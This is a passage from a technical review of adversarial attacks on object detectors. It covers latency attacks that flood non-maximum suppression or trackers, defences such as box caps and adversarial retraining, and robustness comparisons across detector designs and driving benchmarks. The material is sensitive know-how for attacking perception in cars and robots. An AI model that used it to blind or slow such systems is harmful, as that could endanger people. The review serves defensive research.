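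| Perturbation | Boxes entering NMS | NMS time | Real objects still detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 2.2 ms | 100% |
| Weaker, with the term for real objects | 9,000 | 13 ms | 77% |
| Stronger, without that term | 19,200 | 37.1 ms | 18% |

The best-known timing comes from the stronger version of the attack. On video from a car, it increased the time per frame from 24.7 to 62.2 milliseconds, of which NMS took 40.5, and cut the frame rate from about 40 to 16 frames per second. The attack can be stealthy or slow the detector greatly, but these results don't show it doing both at once. Preserving the detection of real objects was also harder outside driving scenes. On PASCAL VOC, the weaker version kept 72% of the real objects but sent only 3,000 boxes to NMS. Driving images leave room for false boxes at the sides, whereas objects in PASCAL VOC photographs can be anywhere.

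Overload drops the terms for box size and real objects and only raises confidence. The formula for NMS time suggests that this works because extra surviving boxes can at most double the time. Chen and colleagues checked this on YOLOv5s by changing the IoU limit. In the median case, about 550 boxes survived and the frame took 200 milliseconds when NMS deleted every overlapping box, compared with about 24,400 boxes and 245 milliseconds when it deleted none.

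The attack also divides the image into a grid and gives more weight to cells where there is still room for new boxes. For most images, it made YOLOv5s send more than 20,000 of its 25,200 candidates to NMS. The time per frame depended heavily on the hardware:

| Hardware | Ordinary images | Overload |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Jetson NX, a small computer for robots and cameras | 23 ms | 230 ms |
| Nvidia 1080 Ti, a desktop graphics card | 11 ms | 62 ms |
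| Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics card | 16 ms | 54 ms |

On the Jetson, altering only a quarter of the images raised the average time per image to 81 milliseconds, or about 12 frames per second. An attacker can also slow the detector by corrupting its memory instead of altering images. In *Bit-Flip Induced Latency Attacks in Object Detection*, Sistla et al. (2025) flipped 31 stored bits that affect NMS, which increased latency by up to 71.6 milliseconds. Defences that check for altered images would not detect this attack.

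### Where the delay comes from

The work grows with the number of box pairs, but *Latency Attack Resilience in Object Detectors* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up to Overload, traces the delay to minor page faults. These occur when a program uses memory that the operating system has set aside but not yet mapped, and the program must wait for the mapping. *Improving Adversarial Resilience and Efficiency in Computer Vision Models* (Chen, 2025) likewise concludes that duplicate removal is the weak point but that page faults account for most of the added time.

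The two explanations are compatible, because the memory that NMS needs can also grow quadratically. Storing one bit for every ordered pair of 24,000 boxes takes 72 megabytes, or about 17,600 memory pages of the common 4-kilobyte size. If page faults are the main cause of the delay, programmers can reduce it by changing how NMS uses memory, without retraining the detector. Chen and colleagues propose an algorithm that chooses between implementations based on the system's current state. This should not affect accuracy as long as all the implementations return the same boxes.

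Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can't Slow me Down*, give a somewhat different account. They found that the bottleneck was calculation on Jetson devices, but on desktop graphics cards it was moving data between the card and the main processor. Faster graphics cards therefore help less than their computing power suggests.

The supplement to that paper, *Can't Slow Me Down* (2025), compares the anchor-based YOLOv5s with the anchor-free YOLOv8s. Both use NMS. The table shows the time per image in milliseconds, with the networks in ONNX, a common format for deploying models:

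| Hardware | YOLOv5s, clean | YOLOv5s, Overload | YOLOv8s, clean | YOLOv8s, Overload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Xavier NX | 57.7 | 447.2 | 58.1 | 59.8 |
| Jetson Orin NX | 30.3 | 100.8 | 30.1 | 33.2 |
| Nvidia 4070 Ti Super | 7.4 | 31.1 | 8.3 | 9.4 |

Overload barely slowed down the anchor-free YOLOv8s. For a 640-pixel image, YOLOv8s has 8,400 candidates, a third as many as YOLOv5s, and therefore a ninth as many possible pairs. This probably explains only part of the difference, because the added delay on the Orin NX was 23 times smaller for YOLOv8s. The attack may also have pushed a smaller share of its candidates over the threshold. Overload still cut the mAP of YOLOv8s on PASCAL VOC from 82.5 to 7.7.

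### How serious the delay is in practice

*Latency NMS Attacks* tested published attacks on several kinds of hardware, with different model formats and lower-precision weights. The attacks caused shorter delays than their papers had reported, and they did not transfer to other models, even within the same family. The tasks that depend on the detector could tolerate the added delay.

There were earlier signs of poor transfer. When Shapira and colleagues computed a Phantom Sponges perturbation on YOLOv5s and applied it to YOLOv3 and YOLOv4, no more than about 10 boxes entered NMS and the time did not increase. The perturbation still severely harmed detection, as the two models found only 10% and 5% of the original objects, respectively. Optimising the perturbation on all three models restored the delay on each, but the attacker must then have the target model, or a copy of it, beforehand.

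Reported attack strengths also differ. *Overload* reports about 20,000 boxes and an mAP near zero for a perturbation with an L2 norm of 15. In the *Can't Slow Me Down* supplement, a norm of 20 lowered the mAP of YOLOv5s only from 73.3 to 66.1, and a norm of 70 was needed to lower it to 4.5. The two experiments used different datasets and may have scaled pixels differently, but the gap is large.

Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* that the same slowdown can be harmless in one system and catastrophic in another, depending on how much spare time the system has and what happens to a late result. For example, a frame that takes 62 milliseconds misses a 33-millisecond deadline but meets a 100-millisecond one. The strongest results are for anchor-based YOLO models on small devices with little time to spare, so they are a poor guide to other systems.

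### What other designs change

The effect of flooding a detector with boxes depends on how the detector removes duplicates:

| Detector | How it limits duplicates | Can extra boxes slow this step? |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv4, YOLOv5 | NMS on all boxes above the threshold | Yes |
| YOLOv8 | NMS on at most 8,400 boxes at 640 pixels | Yes, but only slightly in the tests above |
| Faster R-CNN | NMS on proposals, then on the final boxes | Only to a limited extent |
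| CenterNet | Peak test, then the 100 highest peaks | No |
| YOLOv10, YOLO26 without NMS | Training for one box per object | No |
| DETR, RT-DETR | Training for one box per object, with a fixed number of queries | No |

Faster R-CNN runs NMS twice, but an attacker has less room to increase the computation. The first round already processes proposals with low scores, so raising those scores adds few new boxes. Common implementations also keep at most a few thousand of the top-scoring proposals before this round, and at most 300 then reach the second stage. Even if each of these produced a box for all 20 PASCAL VOC classes, the final round would compare at most 20 × 44,850 = 897,000 pairs of boxes. The caps don't prevent false boxes, though, and Daedalus's method of shrinking boxes could in principle work on the final round too.

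For a 512-pixel image and 80 classes, CenterNet's peak test always covers 1.3 million scores, however many objects the image contains. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Overload can't be applied directly to CenterNet or DETR. Shrinking boxes doesn't help an attacker either, because the peak test doesn't depend on box size.

An attacker can still create false peaks. They need to be only two cells, or 8 pixels, apart, so each class layer has room for 64 × 64 = 4,096 of them. CenterNet's limit of 100 outputs keeps the later stages from receiving them all, but if 100 false peaks score higher than the real ones, the limit excludes every real object, which has the same effect as a vanishing attack.

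The one-to-one heads of YOLOv10 and YOLO26 remove the overlap test. Vina, in *Why Ultralytics YOLO26 removes NMS and how that changes deployment*, presents this mainly as a way to make the detector easier to run on small devices. But an attacker also no longer has to shrink or separate boxes, because only the scoring learned in training prevents duplicates, and the attack changes those scores. If a perturbation gives ten neighbouring points high scores for the same person, NMS would usually reduce them to one box, but a one-to-one head would output all ten.

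The *Can't Slow Me Down* supplement reports nearly constant running times for DETR and its faster, real-time version, RT-DETR, on images with up to 100 objects. Each image is a photograph repeated in a grid, so the test measures the effect of real objects and not of an attack.

### Slowing the tracker instead

*TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith et al., 2026) attacks YOLOv10, YOLO26 and RT-DETR, which don't use NMS. Each detector runs with a tracker, a program that links detections from frame to frame by comparing every new detection with every object it is already following. False detections increase this work immediately, and those that the tracker starts to follow can add to it for dozens of frames.

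The attack on the two YOLO models raises a smooth count of the detections:

$$L_{\text{flood}} = \sum_i \sigma\left(50\,(c_i - 0.25)\right)$$

Here $c_i$ is the confidence of candidate $i$, and 0.25 is the detection threshold. A candidate at 0.05 counts as almost 0, one at 0.24 as 0.38, one at 0.26 as 0.62 and one at 0.90 as almost 1. Unlike a hard count, this version gives a gradient that rewards the attack for moving candidates towards the threshold. A second term spreads the boxes across the image so that the tracker treats them as separate objects. RT-DETR resisted this loss, so Gu and colleagues attacked it with a different one that pushes every query's confidence above the threshold.

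They trained a universal perturbation for each detector, with a limit of 8 brightness levels per pixel, and measured it on 593 new driving frames. The tracker was ByteTrack:

| Detector | Detections per frame | Tracker time | Increase in total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO26n | 6.0 → 9.1 | 2.35 → 2.93 ms | 11% |
| YOLOv10n | 5.9 → 14.2 | 2.26 → 3.60 ms | 24% |
| RT-DETR-l | 22.8 → 65.4 | 3.06 → 6.80 ms | 22% |

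The detectors' own running time stayed within 1% of normal, which confirms that removing NMS prevents the delay inside the detector. However, the detectors can still produce false boxes. In one frame, a perturbation computed for that image increased YOLO26's detections from 7 to 40.

The complete system slowed modestly. At 8 brightness levels, ByteTrack missed no 33-millisecond deadlines with any of the three detectors. At 32 levels, a much more visible change, it missed 62% of them with YOLOv10n, 26% with RT-DETR-l and none with YOLO26n. A slower tracker, OC-SORT, missed all of its deadlines with YOLOv10n.

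These figures vary with the perturbation. A second perturbation, trained for RT-DETR under the same limit and tested on the same frames, raised the number of detections only to 36.8 and the total time by 9%. The small differences in the table are therefore not a reliable basis for ranking the detectors.

Gu and colleagues describe the attack as moving the bottleneck from NMS to the tracker. However, an earlier attack, SlowTrack, overloaded trackers behind detectors that use NMS. Extra boxes can cause delay in both NMS and the tracker, and removing NMS eliminates only the first source of delay.

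### Caps on the number of boxes

The obvious countermeasure is to limit how many boxes reach slow steps such as NMS. With a cap of 1,000 boxes, NMS compares at most 499,500 pairs instead of 259 million. The cap must come before NMS, because a limit on the number of final detections applies only after NMS has run.

A cap usually discards the boxes with the lowest scores, so if false boxes score higher than real ones, the detector stays fast but misses real objects. Wang, Wang and colleagues add that no single cap suits every use, since one that works on a quiet road may be too low for counting people in a crowd. Shapira and colleagues note that if a time limit interrupts the detector every few frames, the attacker achieves much the same result as by slowing it down.

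For detectors without NMS, Gu and colleagues tested a cap between the detector and the tracker. The table shows how many ordinary detections it let through, and how much the attack at 8 brightness levels still slowed the whole system:

| Detector | Cap per frame | Clean detections kept | Slowdown under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR-l | None | 100% | 8% |
| RT-DETR-l | 20 | 70% | 6% |
| RT-DETR-l | 10 | 42% | 1% |
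| YOLO26n | None | 100% | 17% |
| YOLO26n | 10 | 95% | 10% |
| YOLO26n | 5 | 67% | 3% |

For RT-DETR, a cap of 10 discards more than half of the detections on clean images to avoid an 8% slowdown, which is a poor trade-off. The cap would make more sense against a stronger attack that causes missed deadlines. The percentages of detections discarded do not distinguish correct detections from incorrect ones, so the loss of accuracy could be smaller or larger than they suggest. Gu and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows about the cap and gives the false boxes higher scores than the real ones.

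Retraining can reduce the number of false boxes before any cap applies. Wang, Wang and colleagues found that false objects form more easily in the background than on real objects, so their method, Underload, trains the detector on images with adversarial changes concentrated in the background. On PASCAL VOC, it raised the mAP of YOLOv5s under the Overload attack from 4.5 to 53.3 and returned the running time on the Jetson Orin NX to normal.

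The defence reduced accuracy on clean images by an amount that depended on the dataset. The mAP of YOLOv5s fell from 73.3 to 68.9 on PASCAL VOC, from 51.3 to 43.6 on COCO and from 50.7 to 34.6 on BDD100K. The drop was largest, at nearly a third, on BDD100K, which consists of driving scenes, where late detections are the greatest concern.

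## Whether one-stage and anchor-free detectors are easier to attack

One-stage detectors have a reputation for being easier to attack than two-stage detectors. The usual argument is that they have fewer checks, use more context, and did worse in early tests with small patches. *AdROD* (2026), a paper on defending driving systems, points out that Faster R-CNN filters out low-scoring proposals before it classifies anything. YOLO has no such step. On context, Nguyen and colleagues write that two-stage detectors have smaller receptive fields, which makes them more robust to local changes. For the patch tests, they cite DPAttack, a 2020 attack whose developers found two-stage detectors harder to fool.

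The first two premises are weaker than they sound. Faster R-CNN normally passes on its top 300 proposals regardless of score, and with a ResNet-101 backbone it has a larger receptive field than YOLOv4's backbone. The argument that anchor-free detectors are easier to attack is less developed. CenterNet trains only one cell per object to give a high score, so it might have fewer spare candidates when an attack suppresses the best one. Direct comparisons test both claims better than arguments about design do.

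### The same attacks on YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN

Nguyen and colleagues ran five published attacks on YOLOv3 (Darknet-53 backbone) and Faster R-CNN (ResNet-50 backbone), using COCO's 5,000 validation images. Each attack had ten steps. The attacks could change each pixel by at most 10 brightness levels, except for the two patch attacks, DPatch and DPAttack, which had no such limit.

The strongest attack was the untargeted version of TOG, which raises the detector's ordinary loss. Nguyen and colleagues report that it cut the mAP of YOLOv3 by 60.2% and that of Faster R-CNN by 55.6%. However, they also report that YOLOv3's mAP fell from 52.8 to 21.7, which is a drop of 58.9%. Two of their other percentages don't match the mAP figures either, so every drop in the table below is recalculated from the mAP.

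| Attack | Relative drop, Faster R-CNN | Relative drop, YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| TOG, untargeted | 55.6% | 58.9% |
| TOG, vanishing | 30.8% | 39.2% |
| TOG, fabrication | 22.5% | 27.5% |
| EBAD, computed on the target only | 22.4% | 22.0% |
| EBAD, computed on both detectors | 22.5% | 19.7% |
| CAA, computed on both detectors | 16.7% | 16.1% |
| DPAttack | 20.0% | 14.8% |
| DPatch | 6.4% | 4.0% |

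YOLOv3 lost more under all three TOG attacks, and Faster R-CNN lost more under the other five, although some of those gaps are tiny. The DPAttack result is the most surprising because the third premise is based on that attack. The mAP figures for YOLOv3 give only 14.8%, whereas the published figure of 22.7% would support the premise. DPatch barely worked on either detector, probably because its developers designed it to run for thousands of steps.

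The number of attack steps can also change which detector loses more. With one step of untargeted TOG, Faster R-CNN lost 16.9% and YOLOv3 lost 14.8%. With ten steps, YOLOv3 lost slightly more than Faster R-CNN.

YOLOv3 was easier to attack than Faster R-CNN in terms of time, with ten steps of untargeted TOG taking 0.9 seconds per image instead of 3.9. Each step runs the detector forwards and backwards, so a fast detector is usually fast to attack, and an attacker with limited time can take more steps against it.

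### Seven detectors under one attack

Nguyen and colleagues also used EBAD, a mislabelling attack, to compare seven detectors on 500 COCO images. They computed the attack on each detector and tested the altered images on all seven. In the table, the "direct" column gives the relative drop in mAP when a detector was tested on images computed on itself, and the last column gives the average drop for images computed on the other six.

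| Detector | Backbone | Direct | Transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 17.4% | 10.0% |
| RetinaNet | ResNet-50 | 27.4% | 11.1% |
| FCOS | ResNet-50 | 18.3% | 6.6% |
| DETR | ResNet-50 | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| YOLOv3 | Darknet-53 | 22.8% | 5.1% |
| YOLOv3 | MobileNet | 43.4% | 4.4% |
| GLIP, which finds objects from a text description | Swin-T | 14.9% | 4.6% |

RetinaNet and FCOS are the most useful pair for judging the effect of anchors, since here they share a type of backbone. The anchor-free FCOS lost less than RetinaNet in both columns. It lost about as much as the two-stage Faster R-CNN under direct attack, and less under transferred attacks. These results don't support the idea that anchor-free detectors are easier to attack, though FCOS also differs from RetinaNet in other ways, such as predicting centre-ness.

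Changing the backbone of YOLOv3 from Darknet-53 to MobileNet, a small network designed for phones, raised its loss by about 21 points. That is slightly more than the gap between the highest and lowest losses among the four detectors with a ResNet-50 backbone. The MobileNet version was the most vulnerable of the seven detectors to direct attacks and the least vulnerable to transferred attacks, so a single ranking can't describe vulnerability to both kinds of attack.

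These figures come from one attack, one trained model of each kind and a small sample of images. The two tests of EBAD show how much such limits can affect the comparison. On 500 images, YOLOv3 lost 5 points more than Faster R-CNN. On the full 5,000 images, with what appears to be the same attack, YOLOv3 lost 22.0% and Faster R-CNN lost 22.4%.

A third experiment by Nguyen and colleagues is larger and better controlled, although they don't present it as a comparison of designs. They used EBAD to create three sets of altered images from groups of source models, then tested them on 26 detectors. Three of these had a ResNet-101 backbone and had played no part in the attack:

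| Source models | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet | FCOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 | 15.1% | 15.5% | 14.7% |
| Faster R-CNN, YOLOv3, FCOS and SSD | 23.3% | 23.1% | 24.3% |
| YOLOv3 and GLIP | 12.2% | 12.5% | 11.5% |
| None (random noise) | 5.3% | 5.2% | 4.8% |

A two-stage detector, an anchor-based one-stage detector and an anchor-free one-stage detector lost almost the same share of their accuracy. Their losses never differed by much more than a percentage point, whereas changing the source models changed all three losses by about 10 points. Object size mattered far more than the type of detection head. With the first set of images, the three detectors lost 26–28% on small objects and 13–14% on large ones.

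This is good evidence that the choice of head has little effect on how well transferred attacks of this strength work. It is weaker evidence about white-box attacks, which can exploit details of a particular head.

### Attacks that transfer between designs

In their February 2026 benchmark, Winter and colleagues tested stronger transfer attacks on seven detectors trained on COCO, measuring mAP on PASCAL VOC 2007. The most effective attack was OSFD, which weakens the internal features most important to the detector and strengthens those around them, causing false detections. OSFD also uses data augmentation to make the perturbation less dependent on the exact source model. It takes an average of 44 seconds per image.

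The next table gives the relative drop in mAP for OSFD images computed on three source models. Mask R-CNN is a two-stage detector that also outlines each object, and DINO is a later relative of DETR. Both use Swin, a transformer backbone. An asterisk marks results where the source and target models were the same.

| Target | Backbone | Made on YOLOv3 | Made on Faster R-CNN | Made on Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
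| YOLOv3 | Darknet-53 | 91.3%* | 70.4% | 67.3% |
| FCOS | ResNet-50 | 92.6% | 96.7% | 88.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 90.7% | 95.7%* | 89.8% |
| DETR | ResNet-50 | 89.5% | 93.4% | 89.8% |
| Mask R-CNN | Swin-T | 85.5% | 77.6% | 99.4%* |
| YOLOX | CSPNet | 84.3% | 70.2% | 76.1% |
| DINO | Swin-L | 27.3% | 15.4% | 40.2% |

The one-stage detectors did not do consistently worse than Faster R-CNN. FCOS lost slightly more than Faster R-CNN in two of the three columns, but YOLOX, which is also one-stage and anchor-free, lost less in all three.

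The backbone explains more of the pattern. When Winter and colleagues computed the attack on Faster R-CNN, the three detectors with a ResNet-50 backbone lost between 93% and 97%, and the others lost between 15% and 78%. FCOS lost more than Faster R-CNN itself. DINO lost the most when the attack was computed on Mask R-CNN, the only source model that also used a Swin backbone. This is to be expected, because the attack targets features, which come largely from the backbone.

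YOLOX and DINO look like the most robust detectors, but Winter and colleagues used them, like FCOS and DETR, only as transfer targets, and acknowledge that this partly explains why the newer models did well. The effect is easy to see in the version of EBAD aimed at YOLOv3, which computed the attack from several models, including Faster R-CNN but not FCOS. Faster R-CNN lost 72.5% and FCOS only 39.0%, although both have the same type of backbone.

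The universal perturbation from Phantom Sponges gives a fairer comparison between detectors it was not trained on. Winter and colleagues trained it on YOLOv3, and it lowered the mAP of Faster R-CNN by 17.2%, FCOS by 18.8%, DETR by 18.4% and YOLOX by 19.1%. The mAP of YOLOv3 itself fell by only 16.0%. These differences are small and don't usefully separate one-stage from two-stage detectors.

The benchmark also measures how well each detector locates objects when class is ignored, which could show whether designs fail differently. But the published results on this measure for FCOS and Mask R-CNN are identical in every column, although their mAP scores differ. At least one row is probably a copying error, so the mAP results are safer to rely on.

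### White-box attacks on transformers

DINO's resistance to transferred attacks does not mean that it resists an attacker who has its weights. Yahn, Tekin and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, present a white-box attack called AFOG and test it on twelve transformer-based detectors. At each step, the altered image is

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \Pi_{x,\epsilon}(x + A \odot P)$$

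$P$ is an ordinary perturbation, with one value for each pixel. $A$ is a map of weights that scales the perturbation at each pixel, and $\Pi$ keeps the total change within the limit $\epsilon$. If $P$ would change a pixel by 6 brightness levels, a weight of 1.2 makes the change 7.2 levels and a weight of 0.5 makes it 3.

The attack starts with every weight in $A$ at 1 and learns $A$ and $P$ together, using gradients of a loss on the boxes and classes. It can therefore concentrate on the parts of the image where changes do the most damage. These are often the objects, but sometimes parts of the background, such as the sky above a boat. Learning the weights made the attack 15.1% more effective on average than using $P$ alone.

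Yahn and colleagues used ten steps and a limit of about 8 brightness levels. The table gives COCO mAP for five of the twelve detectors, including the results of AFOG's vanishing and fabrication versions:

| Detector | Clean | AFOG | Vanishing | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 42.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 9.8 |
| AlignDETR | 51.4 | 18.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| DINO, Swin-L | 56.8 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 8.6 |
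| EVA, over a billion weights | 62.1 | 12.2 | 4.1 | 8.7 |
| DETA | 62.9 | 25.6 | 3.7 | 4.3 |

The general version of AFOG reduced the mAP of DINO with a Swin-L backbone by 87%, compared with 15% to 40% when Winter and colleagues transferred OSFD to the same type of model. The datasets and trained weights may differ, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The difference in access to the model is a better explanation.

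In the seven-detector comparison, DETR with ResNet-50 lost only 8.0% under direct attack, less than any other model. But it lost 90% under AFOG, so it did well in the comparison because EBAD was a weak attack on it.

DETA and AlignDETR seem fairly robust to the general attack, which left them with mAPs of 25.6 and 18.1, but the vanishing version reduced DETA to 3.7 and the fabrication version reduced AlignDETR to 1.4. An attacker who only wants to cause errors can choose the most effective of the three versions for each detector, which left all twelve detectors with mAPs of at most 5.1.

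Yahn and colleagues also attacked three older detectors on PASCAL VOC. In their table, AFOG reduced the accuracy of YOLOv3 from 83.43 to 2.28, SSD300 from 76.11 to 0.50 and Faster R-CNN from 67.37 to 2.38. Their text instead gives 2.62 for YOLOv3 and 2.07 for Faster R-CNN, which reverses their order. All three detectors lost nearly all their accuracy, and the remaining differences are too small to show which design is more robust. Their results show that neither a second stage nor a transformer protects a detector from a capable white-box attack.

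### Patches on people

Patch attacks rarely reduce a detector's accuracy to zero, so they make differences between detectors easier to see. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, trained a separate patch for each of eleven models and digitally placed it on the middle of a person's body. Each side of the patch was half as long as the shorter side of the person's bounding box, which left the head and limbs visible. They trained the patch to lower the highest "person" confidence in the image, and applied random rotations and brightness changes that made it more suitable for printing.

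A plain grey patch can also make a detector miss someone, by covering part of the body. Liang and colleagues therefore count only the images in which the detector still finds the person behind a grey patch the same size as the adversarial one. An attack succeeds if no reported box has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the person. If the detector finds the person in 300 images with the grey patch, and the adversarial patch succeeds in 150 of those, the success rate is 50%.

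They tested the patches on 331 new photographs similar to those used in training, then on 999 street scenes from the Waymo driving dataset:

| Detector | Similar photographs | Street scenes |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 78.3% | 86.1% |
| YOLO26s | 65.3% | 38.7% |
| RT-DETRv2 | 61.9% | 80.4% |
| YOLO-World, a YOLO version that matches image regions to text | 18.2% | 25.3% |

None of these detectors uses a separate proposal stage or preset anchor boxes, so the test can't show whether either feature helps. The detectors still differ widely, with success rates on similar photographs ranging from 18.2% to 78.3%, and both extremes are YOLO models.

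Which detector is easier to fool also depends on the images. RT-DETRv2 was a little harder to fool than YOLO26s on the similar photographs, but more than twice as easy to fool on street scenes. The first gap is only 3.4 points on at most 331 images, so it could easily be due to chance. The second gap is far too large to be due to chance, but it has at least two possible explanations. YOLO26s may be more robust in street scenes, or its patch may work less well there because Liang and colleagues trained it on other kinds of photographs. Training a new patch on street scenes would help to show which explanation is right.

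The detectors also failed somewhat differently. On street scenes, YOLO11s produced no box in 81.5% of cases and a misplaced box in 4.6%. For RT-DETRv2, the figures were 61.2% and 18.7%. A misplaced box could be more dangerous than a missing one if a robot or car acts on it.

### Painted vehicles in a simulator

*PADetBench* covers many more designs. It tested 48 detectors on driving-simulator images of vehicles carrying published attack patterns. It varied the weather, distance and viewing angle in the same way for every attack, with 7,200 images per attack. One of the strongest attacks was ACTIVE, a camouflage texture that covers the vehicle.

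The table gives mAP at the 0.5 IoU threshold, with recall in the last two columns:

| Detector | Backbone | Clean mAP | mAP, random noise | mAP, ACTIVE | Clean recall | Recall, ACTIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 77.2 | 37.5 | 14.1 | 84.6 | 26.8 |
| RetinaNet | ResNet-50 | 85.0 | 51.1 | 34.9 | 98.0 | 76.4 |
| CenterNet | ResNet-50 | 83.9 | 55.8 | 29.7 | 97.6 | 67.4 |
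| FCOS | ResNeXt-101 | 93.3 | 80.4 | 67.6 | 98.1 | 93.0 |
| YOLOv8 | YOLOv8's own | 92.9 | 79.1 | 76.1 | 97.5 | 90.3 |
| DETR | ResNet-50 | 63.6 | 11.4 | 4.8 | 74.6 | 23.2 |
| DDQ, a later relative of DETR | ResNet-50 | 80.9 | 55.0 | 45.7 | 98.3 | 97.2 |

These results contradict the common claim. Faster R-CNN was among the least robust detectors, while the one-stage detectors YOLOv5 through YOLOv8 all kept recall above 90% under ACTIVE. An updated version of CenterNet with a feature pyramid did better than Faster R-CNN with the same type of backbone but much worse than YOLOv8.

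However, Faster R-CNN had trouble with almost any unusual pattern. Random noise alone cut its mAP by about half. Part of its weakness here is therefore that it detects strange-looking vehicles poorly, which matters in practice but is not specific to adversarial attacks.

Faster R-CNN also does not represent all two-stage detectors. A version called Cascade RPN, which changes how the first stage produces proposals, kept a recall of 74.1% under ACTIVE with a ResNet-50 backbone. Another version, with learned anchor shapes and a larger ResNeXt-101 backbone, kept 91.4%. Recall among these three two-stage detectors ranges from 26.8% to 91.4%, which is wider than the gap between Faster R-CNN and the one-stage YOLOv8.

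How robust a detector appears also depends on the measure. ACTIVE lowered DDQ's recall by only about 1 point but cut its mAP by 44%. Unlike recall, mAP falls when false boxes score higher than correct ones, so DDQ probably still placed boxes around most vehicles but gave them lower scores relative to its false detections. Recall is the benchmark's preferred measure, and it makes DDQ look almost immune to the attack. A system that discards low-confidence boxes might miss many of those vehicles.

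These results cover existing attack patterns, not patterns optimised for each detector. *PADetBench* suggests that newer detectors did well partly because attack methods have not kept up with them. YOLOv8 scored well here, but *TACO*'s truck camouflage, which was optimised against it, defeated it almost completely.

### Anchor-free detectors for laser scans

*Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Chandorkar, Krink et al., 2026) concludes that anchor-free detectors have poor adversarial robustness. This is the most direct recent claim against anchor-free designs, but it concerns detectors that use LiDAR rather than photographs. LiDAR sensors measure distances with laser pulses and produce a cloud of points, in which the detector looks for cars and people.

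They tested four detectors. Two group the points into small three-dimensional cells, called voxels, and two group them into vertical columns, called pillars. CenterPoint and PillarNeSt both use CenterHead, which looks for object centres as peaks in a heatmap, much as CenterNet does. Only PointPillars uses anchors. The table gives the relative drop in AP for cars in nuScenes, a driving dataset, under attacks that add, shift or remove points:

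| Detector | Grouping | Head | Add points | Shift points | Remove points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | Pillars | Anchor-based | 85.4% | 10.0% | 25.9% |
| PillarNeSt | Pillars | CenterHead | 32.2% | 20.2% | 24.6% |
| CenterPoint | Voxels | CenterHead | 3.9% | 65.5% | 15.1% |
| FocalFormer3D | Voxels | Transformer | 7.8% | 38.9% | 20.6% |

CenterPoint did badly when the attack shifted points, but PillarNeSt, which has the same type of head, lost less than a third as much. The gap was even larger on Waymo, where CenterPoint lost 91.0% and PillarNeSt lost 18.6%. How a detector groups points, whether into voxels or pillars, therefore seems to matter more for this attack than whether it uses anchors. Chandorkar and colleagues also note this difference between voxels and pillars.

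PointPillars, which is anchor-based, and PillarNeSt, which is anchor-free, are the closest match for comparing detection heads because both use pillars. PointPillars lost half as much accuracy as PillarNeSt when an attack shifted points, far more when it added points, and about the same when it removed points. Besides their heads, the two differ in backbone and in clean accuracy (35.9 mAP for PointPillars and 66.9 for PillarNeSt).

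Chandorkar and colleagues expected removing points to hurt heatmap-based detectors especially, but CenterPoint lost the least performance of the four detectors on cars in nuScenes. The study included only one anchor-based model, which is far too little evidence for its general conclusion about anchor-free detectors, even for LiDAR. The evidence is weaker still for CenterNet, which takes photographs as input.

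### What else differs between the detectors

Most comparisons between named detectors change several design choices at once, most obviously the backbone. *PADetBench* lists "EfficientNet" among its most robust detectors, but its configuration shows that this is a RetinaNet with an EfficientNet backbone. Its mAP under the ACTIVE attack was 50.6, compared with 34.9 for the RetinaNet with ResNet-50. The FCOS in the same benchmark has a larger backbone than the standard RetinaNet, so the large gap between those two is little evidence about the effect of anchors.

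The detectors also differ in clean accuracy. In the benchmark by Winter and colleagues, the six detectors other than YOLOv3 rank in the same order, from FCOS (lowest) to DINO (highest), for clean mAP and for resistance to OSFD images made on YOLOv3. Images made on Faster R-CNN give the same order. A more accurate detector may assign higher scores to real objects, so an attack has to lower them further. But the more accurate detectors are also newer and have different backbones, and the pattern does not hold everywhere. In *PADetBench*, DDQ had a lower clean mAP than CenterNet but a much higher mAP under the ACTIVE attack.

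Training data could explain some of the advantage of newer models. GLIP and Grounding DINO learned from images paired with text as well as from labelled boxes. When Nguyen and colleagues transferred EBAD from Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, the seven versions of these models lost between 4% and 9%, compared with 15% for Faster R-CNN with ResNet-101. They suggest that larger datasets, new architectures and new training methods may contribute to this, but their experiment can't separate the effects of the three.

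Detectors resize images before processing them, which can weaken an attack. Winter and colleagues tested AFOG on DETR with a limit of 30 brightness levels. The attack reduced mAP from 80.3 to 13.2 when they kept the images at the size used to compute it, but mAP was 66.6 after they resized the altered images to their original dimensions. If two detectors resize an image differently, one may blur away a pattern that the other preserves, and will then look more robust for a reason unrelated to its head.

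Confidence thresholds can have a similar effect on success rates. Liang and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 for YOLO11s, YOLO26s and RT-DETRv2, but 0.3 for YOLO-World, following common practice for each type. If a patch lowers a detector's confidence in a person from 0.9 to 0.4, the detector misses the person at a threshold of 0.5 but still reports them at 0.3. This may partly explain the low success rate of attacks on YOLO-World, though it is also about eight times the size of the two smaller YOLO models.

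An attack can suit one design better than another. DETR looked robust under EBAD but not under AFOG. Chandorkar and colleagues tried to correct for this by including at least one attack they expected to favour each detector, which is fairer than using a single attack for all of them. But even a balanced set can mislead if one of the attacks is poorly developed. The best available estimate of a detector's white-box robustness is its result under the attack that harms it most, and that estimate can only fall as attacks improve.

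## Adversarial training, patch defences and the role of the backbone

Almost all the detectors compared so far were trained only on clean images. Adversarial training adds attacked images or replaces the clean ones with them, so that the network's weights adjust to the attacks. Most patch defences leave the weights unchanged and look for the patch, cover parts of the image or compare the outputs of several detectors. Experiments with adversarial training also give some of the best evidence on whether robustness depends more on the backbone or the head, because researchers can keep the training method fixed and change one part at a time.

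### Training against a loss with several parts

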